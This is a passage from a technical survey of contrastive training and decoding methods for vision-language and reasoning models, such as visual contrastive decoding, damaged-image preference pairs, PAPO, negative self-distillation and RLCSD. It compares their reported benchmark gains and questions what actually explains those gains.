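| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.4 → 28.3 | 26.3 → 24.6 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 33.9 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 16.4 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 43.0 → 43.6 | 29.2 → 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 17.1 → 19.1 | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.9 → 57.0 | 37.5 → 35.4 |

The gains on dishes can't come from a shift towards "yes", because the answers are names, or from the cutoff, because the models used greedy decoding. The contrast may help by penalising names that a model would give to almost any blurred plate of food. If so, a fixed penalty for each name might work as well. On the blind people's photos, VCD lowered all five models' scores.

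VCD also nearly stops models from admitting that they can't tell, which is a serious side effect. Zhang and colleagues counted three abstentions in 21,816 answers about dishes from nine models. This was partly because the prompt didn't invite the models to abstain. But when the researchers added an instruction to answer "UNKNOWN" if unsure, the noisy copy usually responded to it more strongly than the full model did, so subtracting the copy's predictions made abstaining less likely.

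Their solution is to leave the abstention instruction out of the subtraction:

$$g + \alpha\,(c - r)$$

Here $g$ is the prediction from the clear image with the instruction, $c$ the prediction from the clear image without it, and $r$ the prediction from the noisy image without it. With LLaVA-Mistral, this formula gave as many correct answers as ordinary subtraction with the instruction and twice as many justified abstentions. Training pairs could have the same side effect. If the rejected answers come from noisy images and often express doubt, the model may learn not to express doubt even when it should.

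### Training pairs from damaged images

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes POVID, which uses reference answers from an existing dataset as the chosen answers. For the rejected answers, GPT-4V, a stronger model, rewrites the reference answers to include plausible mistakes, and the model being trained adds the mistakes it makes when given noisy images.

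For the second kind, the model reads the reference answer up to each position and gives its most likely next word for the noisy image, instead of writing a whole answer. After "there are a knife and", it might choose "fork" where the reference says "plate". The two answers stay close in length and wording, which removes some side effects. The noise has to be moderate, because too much makes "pixel" the most likely word. The model produces these words as it trains, so they reflect its current mistakes.

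An unusual feature of POVID's loss is that it measures the noise-induced words with the *noisy* image as the input:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid \text{noisy image})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid \text{noisy image})}$$

Training lowers this value, so it directly discourages guesses about unclear pictures. Any benefit for clear pictures has to come from generalisation.

Zhou and colleagues tested each source of rejected answers separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

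| Rejected answers | Captions with invented objects | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.8 | 85.90 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4 | 85.19 |
| GPT-4V's mistakes only | 39.6 | 86.04 |
| Both | 31.8 | 86.90 |

Training with noisy images alone greatly reduced invented objects in captions but slightly lowered accuracy on POPE. It also helped less than training with GPT-4V's mistakes. All three trained versions used the reference answers as the chosen answers, so some of the improvement may come from imitating those.

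STIC, the method of Deng and colleagues, needs no reference answers. As in the skier example, LLaVA-1.6 writes both descriptions of each of 6,000 unlabelled photographs. Only about half of the rejected descriptions come from damaged images, and the rest from a prompt that invites the model to imagine things. After the model trains on these pairs, a second stage reuses some labelled instruction data, with the model's own image descriptions added to the prompts.

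The full procedure raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% across seven tests. When Deng and colleagues trained on only the chosen descriptions, results on three tests averaged 2.5% lower than with the pairs, so the rejected descriptions contribute. But this comparison removes the bad prompts and the damaged images together, and the bad prompts may account for most of the difference.

### Fitting the pairs without looking

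A model can learn to prefer the chosen answer without using the image. If the chosen description has a blue sky and the rejected one a purple sky, the model can fit the pair by learning that skies are rarely purple, which it could learn from text alone.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate the two ways of fitting a pair. With question $x$, image $m$, chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the model's preference is

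$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi(y_l \mid x,m)} = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \bigl[v(y_w) - v(y_l)\bigr], \qquad v(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,m)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the preference from text alone, and the bracket is what the image adds. DPO rewards an increase in either.

The developers of mDPO, a method from 2024, found that this happens in practice. They trained models on preference pairs with all the images removed, and the models did about as well as those trained with the images. Their remedy adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes:

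$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y_w \mid x, m) - h(y_w \mid x, m')\,]\bigr)$$

Here $m'$ is an image with little useful information left, and $h$ is the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point. A model that ignores images gives the same $h$ for the original image and $m'$, so this part of its loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69, even if it knows what skies usually look like.

This prevents the text-only shortcut, but the model can also lower the loss by making the answer less likely with the damaged image, without making it more likely with the real one. To limit this, mDPO adds a term that keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling when the model sees the real image. The model could still learn to recognise the damage, such as a black rectangle, and respond to that instead of to the missing content.

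### Which part of the image to remove

Feng and colleagues hide only 9% of each image, but try to hide the part that matters. They make 30 copies of the image with different random masks and compare each with the original using CLIP, a network that represents images by their content. The copy least similar to the original becomes the rejected image. They then train LLaVA-1.5-7B on these image pairs and on ordinary answer pairs that a larger model had ranked.

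| Rejected image | Answer quality (0–6) | Answers with errors | Captions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key content hidden | 3.03 | 36% | 10.3% |
| All black | 2.90 | 41% | 12.3% |
| Cropped | 2.69 | 42% | 11.3% |
| 30% of blocks hidden | 2.64 | 42% | 14.1% |
| Rotated | 2.47 | 46% | 12.5% |

The first two columns come from MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 questions, so the gap between 36% and 41% is about five answers. The caption results show the same pattern. The kind of damage seems to matter more than the amount, since hiding 30% of the image in blocks worked worse than hiding a carefully chosen 9%. But Feng and colleagues didn't compare their masks with random masks of the same size, so the benefit could come partly from using small masks.

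Poorly chosen damage may do more harm than good. Feng and colleagues also trained with each of the two losses alone, and the better run scored 2.81 for answer quality. Runs that used both losses with cropped, rotated or block-masked images scored lower.

The full method also reduced the share of real objects that the model mentioned on AMBER, the caption test in the table, from 51.0% to 46.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a more cautious style. Some of the fall in errors therefore probably comes from leaving out uncertain objects, but the share of captions with errors fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, which seems too large a drop for this to be the only cause.

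*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) edits the image instead of masking it. GPT-4o-mini lists the objects that the question and answer mention, a detector finds them in the picture, and an image generator removes 30% of them or replaces them with something plausible. A photograph with a car removed still looks normal, so it should be harder for the model to rely on visible damage.

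Wu and colleagues report cutting hallucination rates by 85.9% on one test and 49.8% on another. Their training uses edited images, altered questions and rejected answers, and gives extra weight to the words that name objects, so these figures don't measure how much the edited images contribute.

### Rewarding the model for needing the image

Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO) uses a similar comparison in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first read 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained with ordinary checkable rewards. They judged that 67% of the errors came from misreading the picture, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. The checkable reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives no direct credit for reading the picture correctly.

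To measure how much an answer $o$ depends on the picture, PAPO computes its probability with the real image $I$ and with a copy that has 60% of its patches hidden:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}$$

where $q$ is the question. A ratio near 1 means that the hidden patches made no difference. The training objective adds the corresponding KL divergence to the usual reinforcement-learning objective $\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{RL}}$:

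$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_{\text{mask}})\bigr) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

Training maximises $\mathcal{J}$, so it pushes the two predictions apart. The last two terms penalise entropy, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the strength of each term. The weakened copy shares the full model's weights, so it changes as the full model trains.

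The table gives average accuracy. GRPO and DAPO are two versions of the underlying reinforcement learning.

| Model and baseline | Baseline | With PAPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 17.5% |

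The 17.5% figure is misleading because the DAPO baseline for the 7B model collapsed late in training and ended below the GRPO baseline. The other gains are two to three points. For the 7B model with GRPO, about 60% of the total gain comes from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other scores is 1.3 points. Counting depends heavily on the picture, so this result still fits the idea that PAPO improves perception.

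Wang and colleagues also report 30.5% fewer perception errors, again from reading answers by hand. If perception errors made up 67% of all errors and nothing else changed, total errors should have fallen by about a fifth. But on the four tests they took the wrong answers from, the 3B model's accuracy rose by an average of only 1.2 points, or about 2% fewer errors. Many answers that no longer had perception errors must still have been wrong for other reasons, or the model must have made new mistakes elsewhere.

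Another method, NoisyRollout, uses degraded images in a simpler way. It adds answers written from mildly distorted images to each group and uses the checkable reward to separate good answers from bad ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised the 3B model's score to 50.6, compared with 49.9 for PAPO and 51.9 for the two methods combined.

### How a model can raise the divergence without seeing better

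The KL term compares two of the model's own predictions, and neither has to be right. Suppose the model gives the correct count a probability of 80% with the real image and 50% with the masked one, and in each case gives the rest to a single wrong count. The KL divergence is 0.19. If training lowers the second figure to 1% and leaves the first at 80%, the divergence rises to 3.19, even though the model is no more likely to answer correctly with the real image. As the probability of the correct count with the masked image approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, while the reward for a correct answer never exceeds 1.

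The term can therefore overwhelm the reward if its weight is too high. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the 3B model improved, but with 0.04 its average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without the term. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 when Wang and colleagues used no entropy penalty. It began to write words unrelated to the problem, and the entropy of its predictions rose for both the real and the masked image.

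This rise in entropy led to the double entropy loss, the pair of penalties at the end of the objective. Penalising entropy for the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. Penalising it for the real image alone prevented the collapse and gave the 7B model an average accuracy of 61.1%, while penalising both gave 61.7%. Holding the model closer to its starting version also prevented the collapse, but average accuracy was only 60.4%.

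The entropy penalties stop the failure that Wang and colleagues observed, but the divergence still doesn't measure how well the model uses the image. In the counting example, the masked prediction moves from an even split to 99% confidence in the wrong count. This lowers its entropy, so the penalty would reward the change.

Hiding the whole image made collapse more likely and gave a smaller gain than hiding 60%, probably because the model can satisfy the term by reacting to any picture. Wang and colleagues also found that random masks worked better than masks aimed at the main objects, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. Mask size may explain the difference. Covering the most prominent 60% of a picture removes nearly every object, so the comparison gives little evidence of which one matters, while a 9% mask can hide one object and leave the rest.

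### Missing and overlong documents

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same subtraction for questions that come with a document. The full model receives the document and the question, and the weakened copy receives only the question. The score has the same form as VCD's, with the document in place of the image.

Suppose a document says a company has moved from York to Leeds, but the model learned York in training. The model gives Leeds a probability of 40% with the document and 5% without it, and York gets the rest in each case. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the contrast raises Leeds to 70%, because the document made that answer eight times as likely.

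However, a document can be factually wrong, which is rarely a problem with a photograph when the question is about the photograph itself. If the company never moved, the copy without the document is more accurate than the full model, and the contrast makes the full model worse. Context-aware decoding strengthens agreement with the document, so it improves accuracy only when the document is right. The copy may also answer "I don't know" more often than the full model, in which case the subtraction would discourage abstaining, as it does with noisy images.

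Context-DPO, from 2024, trains this preference into the weights. Its questions come with documents that contradict well-known facts. The chosen answers follow the document, and the rejected ones give the well-known fact, which the model probably remembers. A model could fit these pairs by avoiding familiar answers without reading the document, a shortcut like the one in image training. Keeping the answer fixed and changing only the document, as mDPO does with images, would test for this.

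LongPO (2025) addresses the opposite problem, where a document is so long that the model overlooks the relevant part. The model answers a question once from a short extract and once from the whole document that contains it. Training then uses the whole document as the input, with the answer from the extract as the chosen response and the answer from the whole document as the rejected one.

LongPO trains the model in its handicapped state, on the long document, whereas the methods that use damaged images usually train it on the clear picture and move it away from mistakes that it makes mainly on the damaged one. LongPO's rejected answers therefore contain errors that the model makes in the very situation its developers want to improve. By the formula for DPO's target, training with $\beta = 1$ would make the model answer as well from the long document as from the extract, but no better. If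 the model gets a question wrong even with the right paragraph in front of it, it has no correct answer to learn from.

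## What does a model learn by moving away from a badly prompted copy of itself?

Asking a model for a bad answer is easier than damaging its input or switching off its layers. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model the same request with two different prompts, one encouraging a principle such as harmlessness and the other encouraging the model to break it. They labeled the answer to the first prompt as the better one, trained a preference model on the pairs and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They argued that opposite prompts produce answers that differ more clearly, which gives cleaner labels. RLCD did better on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines than RLAIF, a method in which an AI model supplies the feedback, both when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs and when a 30-billion-parameter model did.

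Opposite prompts make the labels easier to predict, but as with any weakened copy, training rewards every difference the prompts create between the answers. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the answer to the good prompt may not be the better one, because models misread instructions and sampling is random. To address this, it has the model score both answers before training.

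In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid having models score their own answers, because small models are poor judges. When Mistral-7B graded its own answers out of five, it gave about 80% of them a four. They instead asked the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score, which they raised from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds to make the pairs harder to tell apart. Their best model reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also offer a proof that the answers written for a perfect score are better, but it assumes that the score a model associates with an answer centres on the answer's true quality, which is the point in doubt. Their models had already trained on ordinary preference data, so the method still relied on earlier grades.

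These methods are now mainly of historical interest. More recent ones use the bad prompt to judge single tokens.

### Negative Self-Distillation

The method of Pei and colleagues, Negative Self-Distillation (NSD), trains a model on maths problems without an answer key. For each problem:

1. The full model writes a solution.
2. The same model reads the problem and the solution and writes an instruction of two or three sentences that begins "You are a student who...". The instruction describes a bad habit, recommends a tempting shortcut and forbids the check that would catch the mistake.
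3. Two frozen copies of the starting model compute the probability of every token in the solution. The reference copy gets only the problem, while the weakened copy also gets the bad instruction.
4. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the bad instruction made more likely.

The weakened copy never writes an answer of its own. Both copies score the same text, so the method avoids the differences in overall length and format that come with pairs of complete answers. The loss for each token is

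$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{G_t}{2 - p_\theta} + \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_\theta}, \qquad G_t = \max(0,\; p_{\mathrm{neg}} - p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{neg}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training, the reference copy and the weakened copy give the token. $G_t$ is the *gate*, which is zero unless the bad instruction raises the token's probability. The fraction is a bounded form of the unlikelihood penalty: passing $-\log(1-p_\theta)$ through the logistic function gives $1/(2-p_\theta)$, which stays between 0.5 and 1. The last term is the *anchor*, which holds the model near its starting point, with $\alpha = 0.01$.

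Suppose a solution contains a comma and a word, such as "clearly", that skips over a step. The bad instruction makes the word four times as likely but barely changes the comma's probability. The last three rows of the table show how strongly each version of the penalty pushes down each token's logit at the first update.

| | Reasoning word | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Normal probability | 0.10 | 0.990 |
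| Probability with the bad instruction | 0.40 | 0.992 |
| Gate | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Push from plain unlikelihood | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Push with the gate added | 0.030 | 0.0020 |
| Push with the gate and the bounded penalty | 0.0075 | 0.00002 |

Plain unlikelihood pushes the comma down ten times as hard as the word, which would soon damage the model's grammar. With the gate, training pushes the word down 15 times as hard as the comma, and with the bounded penalty, it pushes the word down about 385 times as hard.

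The anchor pushes the other way, by 0.0009 for the word and 0.0001 for the comma, so the comma's probability rises slightly. An exact KL penalty would do nothing at the first update, when the model and the reference copy are identical. The anchor, however, is computed only from the token the model wrote and leaves out a factor of $1/p_\theta$, so on average it favours tokens that were already likely and may make the model a little more certain of its usual choices. Pei and colleagues don't report a run with the anchor alone, which would measure how much this contributes.

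The researchers removed the anchor from a run with Qwen3-4B. The model's distance from its starting point began to swing widely, and the average gate value dropped sharply around step 120. They call this a collapse, but their evidence is a training log, not an accuracy test.

### Gains on mathematics

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH, a standard collection of problems, and tested them on seven problem sets, including HMMT, a university-run tournament, and three years of AIME, a difficult American school competition. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

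| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Self-Distillation | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Imitating a copy that has the solution | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Rewarding confidence (Intuitor) | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Rewarding the majority answer (TTRL) | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The gains for the two larger models are well beyond chance. The 95% interval for the 4B model's gain runs from 5.4 to 9.5 points. Its accuracy rose most on hard problems, from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 8.3 points for the 4B model and 9.7 for the 8B model, so the method does more than make the models repeat their best answers reliably.

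Pei and colleagues attribute the gains to avoiding flawed reasoning, and suggest that larger models improve more because they write better bad instructions.

### Avoiding flaws or deliberating longer?

The bad instruction matters less than this explanation implies. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with a random Wikipedia article, introduced as context that might be useful, the training worked nearly as well. In another version of the training, which uses the loss as a negative reward for each token, the article worked better than the tailored instruction. It raised the average score on four tests by 5.0, 5.9 and 5.8 points for the three model sizes, compared with 2.5, 5.1 and 2.8 for the tailored instruction.

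An unrelated article in the prompt doesn't give the copy any particular bad habit, so the method can't depend on identifying specific flaws. Pei and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text degrades reasoning in general. If so, the copy's errors may still resemble the full model's own. But the article could also change how the copy writes, for instance by making it reach conclusions too quickly, and training would then move the model away from doing that.

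The gate doesn't rule this out. Pei and colleagues sorted tokens into task tokens, such as digits and mathematical symbols, and style tokens, such as punctuation, connectives and hedges. With a tailored instruction, the gate gave the average style token about 3.5 times as much weight as the average task token. The ratio was 2.6 with the Wikipedia article and 5.4 for the loss that imitates a copy with the solution. The gate filters out more style than that loss does, but most of what it penalises may still be wording. Some of that wording could matter, because the style tokens include "wait", "maybe" and "therefore", which often mark a choice between checking a step and moving on.

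The trained 4B model checked itself more often. Pei and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "let me verify" and "on second thought", which rose from an average of 3.6 to 7.5 per answer. The loss rewards these phrases only weakly, through the anchor. They probably became more common because training made competing words less likely.

| Test | Reflection phrases per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
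| AIME 2024 | 6.8 → 6.9 | 23.8 → 35.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.2 → 7.5 | 20.4 → 31.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.7 → 8.1 | 10.8 → 16.3 |

The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME 2024, where the number of reflection phrases hardly changed, which suggests that reflection alone doesn't explain the improvement. A few rambling answers could distort these averages, and a count of phrases doesn't distinguish a useful check from an empty one.

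Qwen3 allows a better test because it has a *thinking mode*, in which it reasons at length before answering. All the results above are with this mode off. If training mainly taught the model to deliberate, it should help much less with the mode on, when the model already deliberates. That is roughly what happened. The 4B model's average gain fell from 7.5 points with the mode off to 3.0 with it on. OlympiadBench alone accounted for 12 of the 21 points gained across the seven tests, and the average gain on the other six was 1.5 points.

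The OlympiadBench result is odd because, before training, the model scored lower in thinking mode (45.9%) than without it (47.8%). Reasoning at length should help on olympiad problems, so unfinished answers or trouble with the answer checker may have lowered the thinking-mode score. Training may have fixed that problem rather than improved the model's mathematics.

The model also had less room to improve in thinking mode, especially on AMC 2023, where it already scored 97.2%. But it had plenty of room on AIME 2026, and accuracy there rose only from 67.5% to 67.7%, compared with a rise from 17.9% to 29.2% with thinking off. Switching on thinking mode raises the untrained model's score on AIME 2024 from 23.8% to 75.8%, far more than the training does.

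The most likely explanation is that the model learned mostly to deliberate, with perhaps a small improvement in reasoning beyond that. Comparing accuracy at equal answer lengths would separate the two effects, but Pei and colleagues don't report how long the trained model's answers were. One of their examples fits this explanation well. On a geometry problem that the original model failed in all eight attempts, the trained model tried several guesses, found that none worked, and derived a quadratic equation instead. It solved the problem in four of eight attempts. This behaviour is useful, but it is also what thinking mode is designed to produce.

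### When the ordinary model is the weaker copy

The comparison can also run the other way, with the ordinary model as the weaker of the two. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a "student" writes an answer from the problem alone. A "teacher", which is the same model with a verified solution in its prompt, then computes the probability of each token in that answer. The signal for a token is the log-ratio

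$$u_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

and training moves the student towards the teacher. By the reasoning given earlier for pairs of answers, $u_t$ measures how strongly a token suggests that the writer had the solution to hand. Correct steps suggest this, but so does a brisk and confident tone.

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, found that the average size of the signal was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, a ratio of about three to one. A teacher that has read the solution writes more briefly, hedges less and explores fewer alternatives, and the student picks up these habits. They call this *privilege-induced style drift*. In their maths runs, all four existing methods of this kind made answers shorter as training went on, and two also became unstable, with a sharp fall in reward.

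Their remedy is to give a second teacher a *wrong* solution. They take it from one of the student's own failed attempts and present it with exactly the same wording, including a label that calls its final answer correct. Both teachers then write like someone who has read a solution, but only one of them has read a right one. The new signal is the difference between their log-ratios, in which the student's probability cancels:

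$$u_t^{\text{right}} - u_t^{\text{wrong}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{right solution})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{wrong solution})}$$

Here are two tokens with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Student | Right solution | Wrong solution | Signal from right solution | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 20% | 40% | 38% | +0.69 | +0.05 |
| "7", a correct result | 50% | 70% | 20% | +0.34 | +1.25 |

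The ordinary signal rewards "Therefore" twice as much as the correct digit. Subtraction strengthens the reward for the digit and almost removes the reward for "Therefore", because any solution makes that word more likely.

The cancellation works only to the extent that the wrong and right solutions affect style in the same way. Wrong solutions also vary, and one that makes a different mistake from the student's gives little information about the student's steps, so Pan and colleagues average the probabilities from four wrong solutions. They never use the answer being graded as its own hint, because a teacher that has just read an answer gives nearly all of that answer's tokens a very high probability.

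RLCSD starts from GRPO, the reinforcement learning with checked answers described earlier, and uses the contrast only to adjust how much credit each token receives. The adjustment applies to about 20–30% of tokens and can never switch a token between credit and blame. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests and on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. All the models ran in thinking mode.

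| Model | Maths: before | GRPO | RLCSD | Puzzles: before | GRPO | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 77.3 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 66.1 |

RLCSD beats GRPO by only 0.1 to 1.4 points on maths, which is hard to tell from chance. It beats GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on the puzzles. The lead is often larger on puzzles with more characters than any in the training data, so the models learned something that carries over to harder cases.

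The wrong-solution teacher is essential to this result. When Pan and colleagues used only the right solution and kept the rest of the method, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% on maths, lower than before training, and its answers became shorter. Adding the wrong solutions raised the maths average to 78.4% and the puzzle average from 61.5% to 68.2%. Adding them to two older methods raised those methods' maths averages by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

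Checking the answers is just as important. When the contrast alone set the direction of each update, the maths average was 75.7%, almost exactly where the model started. So even after the subtraction, the contrast helps decide which steps deserve credit for a right answer but is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. NSD doesn't check answers, which is another reason to doubt that its gate finds mainly errors.

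### Reversing the teacher's signal

If a teacher that has the solution discourages deliberation, a simpler remedy is to train the student away from that teacher. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that, among the tokens with the strongest signals, the teacher made words like "Given" and "Assign" more likely, and "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" less likely. That is reasonable for a writer who already knows the answer, but the student doesn't know it and may need to look for alternatives.

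Their method, AntiSD, adds a reversed version of the signal to GRPO's reward:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{u_t}) - \log 2\bigr]$$

A token that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does gets a bonus of at most 0.35. Without this limit, just changing the sign of $u_t$ would let a single "Wait" outweigh a whole solution, because $u_t$ sometimes falls below −20. Penalties have no limit. A token with $u_t = 2$ gets a penalty of 0.72, and one with $u_t = 10$ gets a penalty of about 4.7.

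The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests. Both of the last two columns include GRPO's reward for right answers.

| Model | Before | GRPO alone | Towards the teacher | Away from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
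| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

Moving towards the teacher was worse than ignoring it in every case, and moving away from it was better. Shen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which inflates every trained model's score, but the differences for the Qwen3 models are too large for this to explain. When they continued training Qwen3-8B with AntiSD after 200 steps of GRPO, its average rose from 57.4% to 65.0% in another 30 steps.

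Much of the increase probably comes from restoring an ability the model already had. Pan and colleagues measured 74.2% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode before any training. Shen and colleagues started with the model at 25.5%, which matches its usual score with thinking off. GRPO raised it to 73.5% and AntiSD to 78.4%. NSD, which needed no answer key, raised the 8B model from 28.8% to 39.6%, only about a quarter of the difference between the two modes. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already reasons at length, gained only 2.1 points more from AntiSD than from GRPO.

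The reversed signal is also unstable because it gives the student no point at which to stop moving away from the teacher. Shen and colleagues therefore switch the extra term off whenever the teacher's predictions become too certain. Without this switch, two Qwen3 models improved faster at first and then collapsed near step 90, while an Olmo model trained without trouble. When they removed the teacher and rewarded tokens according to the student's own probabilities, all three models they tried collapsed within about 70 steps, so the benefit depends on comparing the student with the teacher.

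In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reverse the signal only in correct answers. Their method, RLRT, gives extra credit to tokens that the student chose against the teacher's prediction, because they regard these as the student's own successful ideas. On six maths tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 37.4% with RLRT, compared with 31.7% with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 72.0%, compared with 70.4%.

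Kim and colleagues' theory doesn't explain this success. They model the teacher as the student on the condition that it succeeds. If $f(v)$ is the chance of ending with a right answer after token $v$, and $\bar f$ is the average chance, then

$$p_{\text{teacher}}(v) = p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\frac{f(v)}{\bar f}$$

So if the student gives a token a higher probability than this teacher does, that token *lowers* the chance of success. RLRT multiplies the credit for each token in a right answer by $p_{\text{student}}/p_{\text{teacher}}$, which equals $\bar f/f(v)$. But token $v$ appears in right answers in proportion to $p_{\text{student}}(v)\,f(v)$, so the factor $f(v)$ cancels. At full strength and with no limit on the weights, the student would on average learn nothing from the right answers. The method must work because a model that has read a solution differs from this ideal teacher. Such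 a model also avoids deliberation, and reversing that habit helps.

One of Kim and colleagues' experiments supports this. They inserted "Wait, let me reconsider." into answers to hard problems and let the model continue. Inserting it where student and teacher disagreed most turned about 18% of wrong answers into right ones, twice the rate at a random point. After 100 steps of RLRT, that 18% rose to over 40%. Deliberation evidently does cause some right answers, and is most useful where the student and teacher disagree most.

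But more deliberation isn't always better. When Kim and colleagues applied the reversed signal to wrong answers too, the answers kept getting longer and training collapsed around step 40.

### Solutions to other problems

The solution in the teacher's prompt may not even have to be for the problem the student is solving. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained students towards a teacher, as is usual, but gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint. With Qwen3-8B, this method, called OP²SD, raised average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 from 20.4% to 41.4%. Giving the teacher the solution to the same problem raised it only to 31.1%.

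They then varied the teacher's prompt for Qwen3-4B, with thinking off for both student and teacher. The averages below cover the same three tests.

| Text added to the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The final answer to the problem | 15.3 |
| The solution to the problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1 |
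| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

The student learned more when the teacher was given a single algebra solution containing a mistake than when it was given the correct solution to every problem. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the worked solution changes how the teacher writes, and that the student learns that way of writing rather than facts about the answer. An irrelevant solution can therefore be a useful good example, just as irrelevant text was a useful bad example in the Wikipedia result.

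Longer answers can't be the whole explanation. After training with the 1 + 1 example, the student wrote about 19,000 tokens per answer and was nearly always wrong, while after training with the algebra example it wrote about 6,400. The 4B student trained with solutions to other problems beat the one trained with the right solutions at almost any limit on answer length. The 8B student did so only when its answers could run long, which is consistent with better use of long deliberation.

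The row with nothing added casts some doubt on the whole comparison. There the teacher had the same weights and information as the student at the start, so training should have changed almost nothing, but accuracy fell to 0.8%. The loss limits large differences between the two models' predictions, and this limit may let the student drift even when there is nothing to learn. Some prompts could then look good partly because they prevent the drift. Ichihara and colleagues also trained only one model for each row, so small differences, such as the one between the correct and the faulty algebra solution, may be due to chance.

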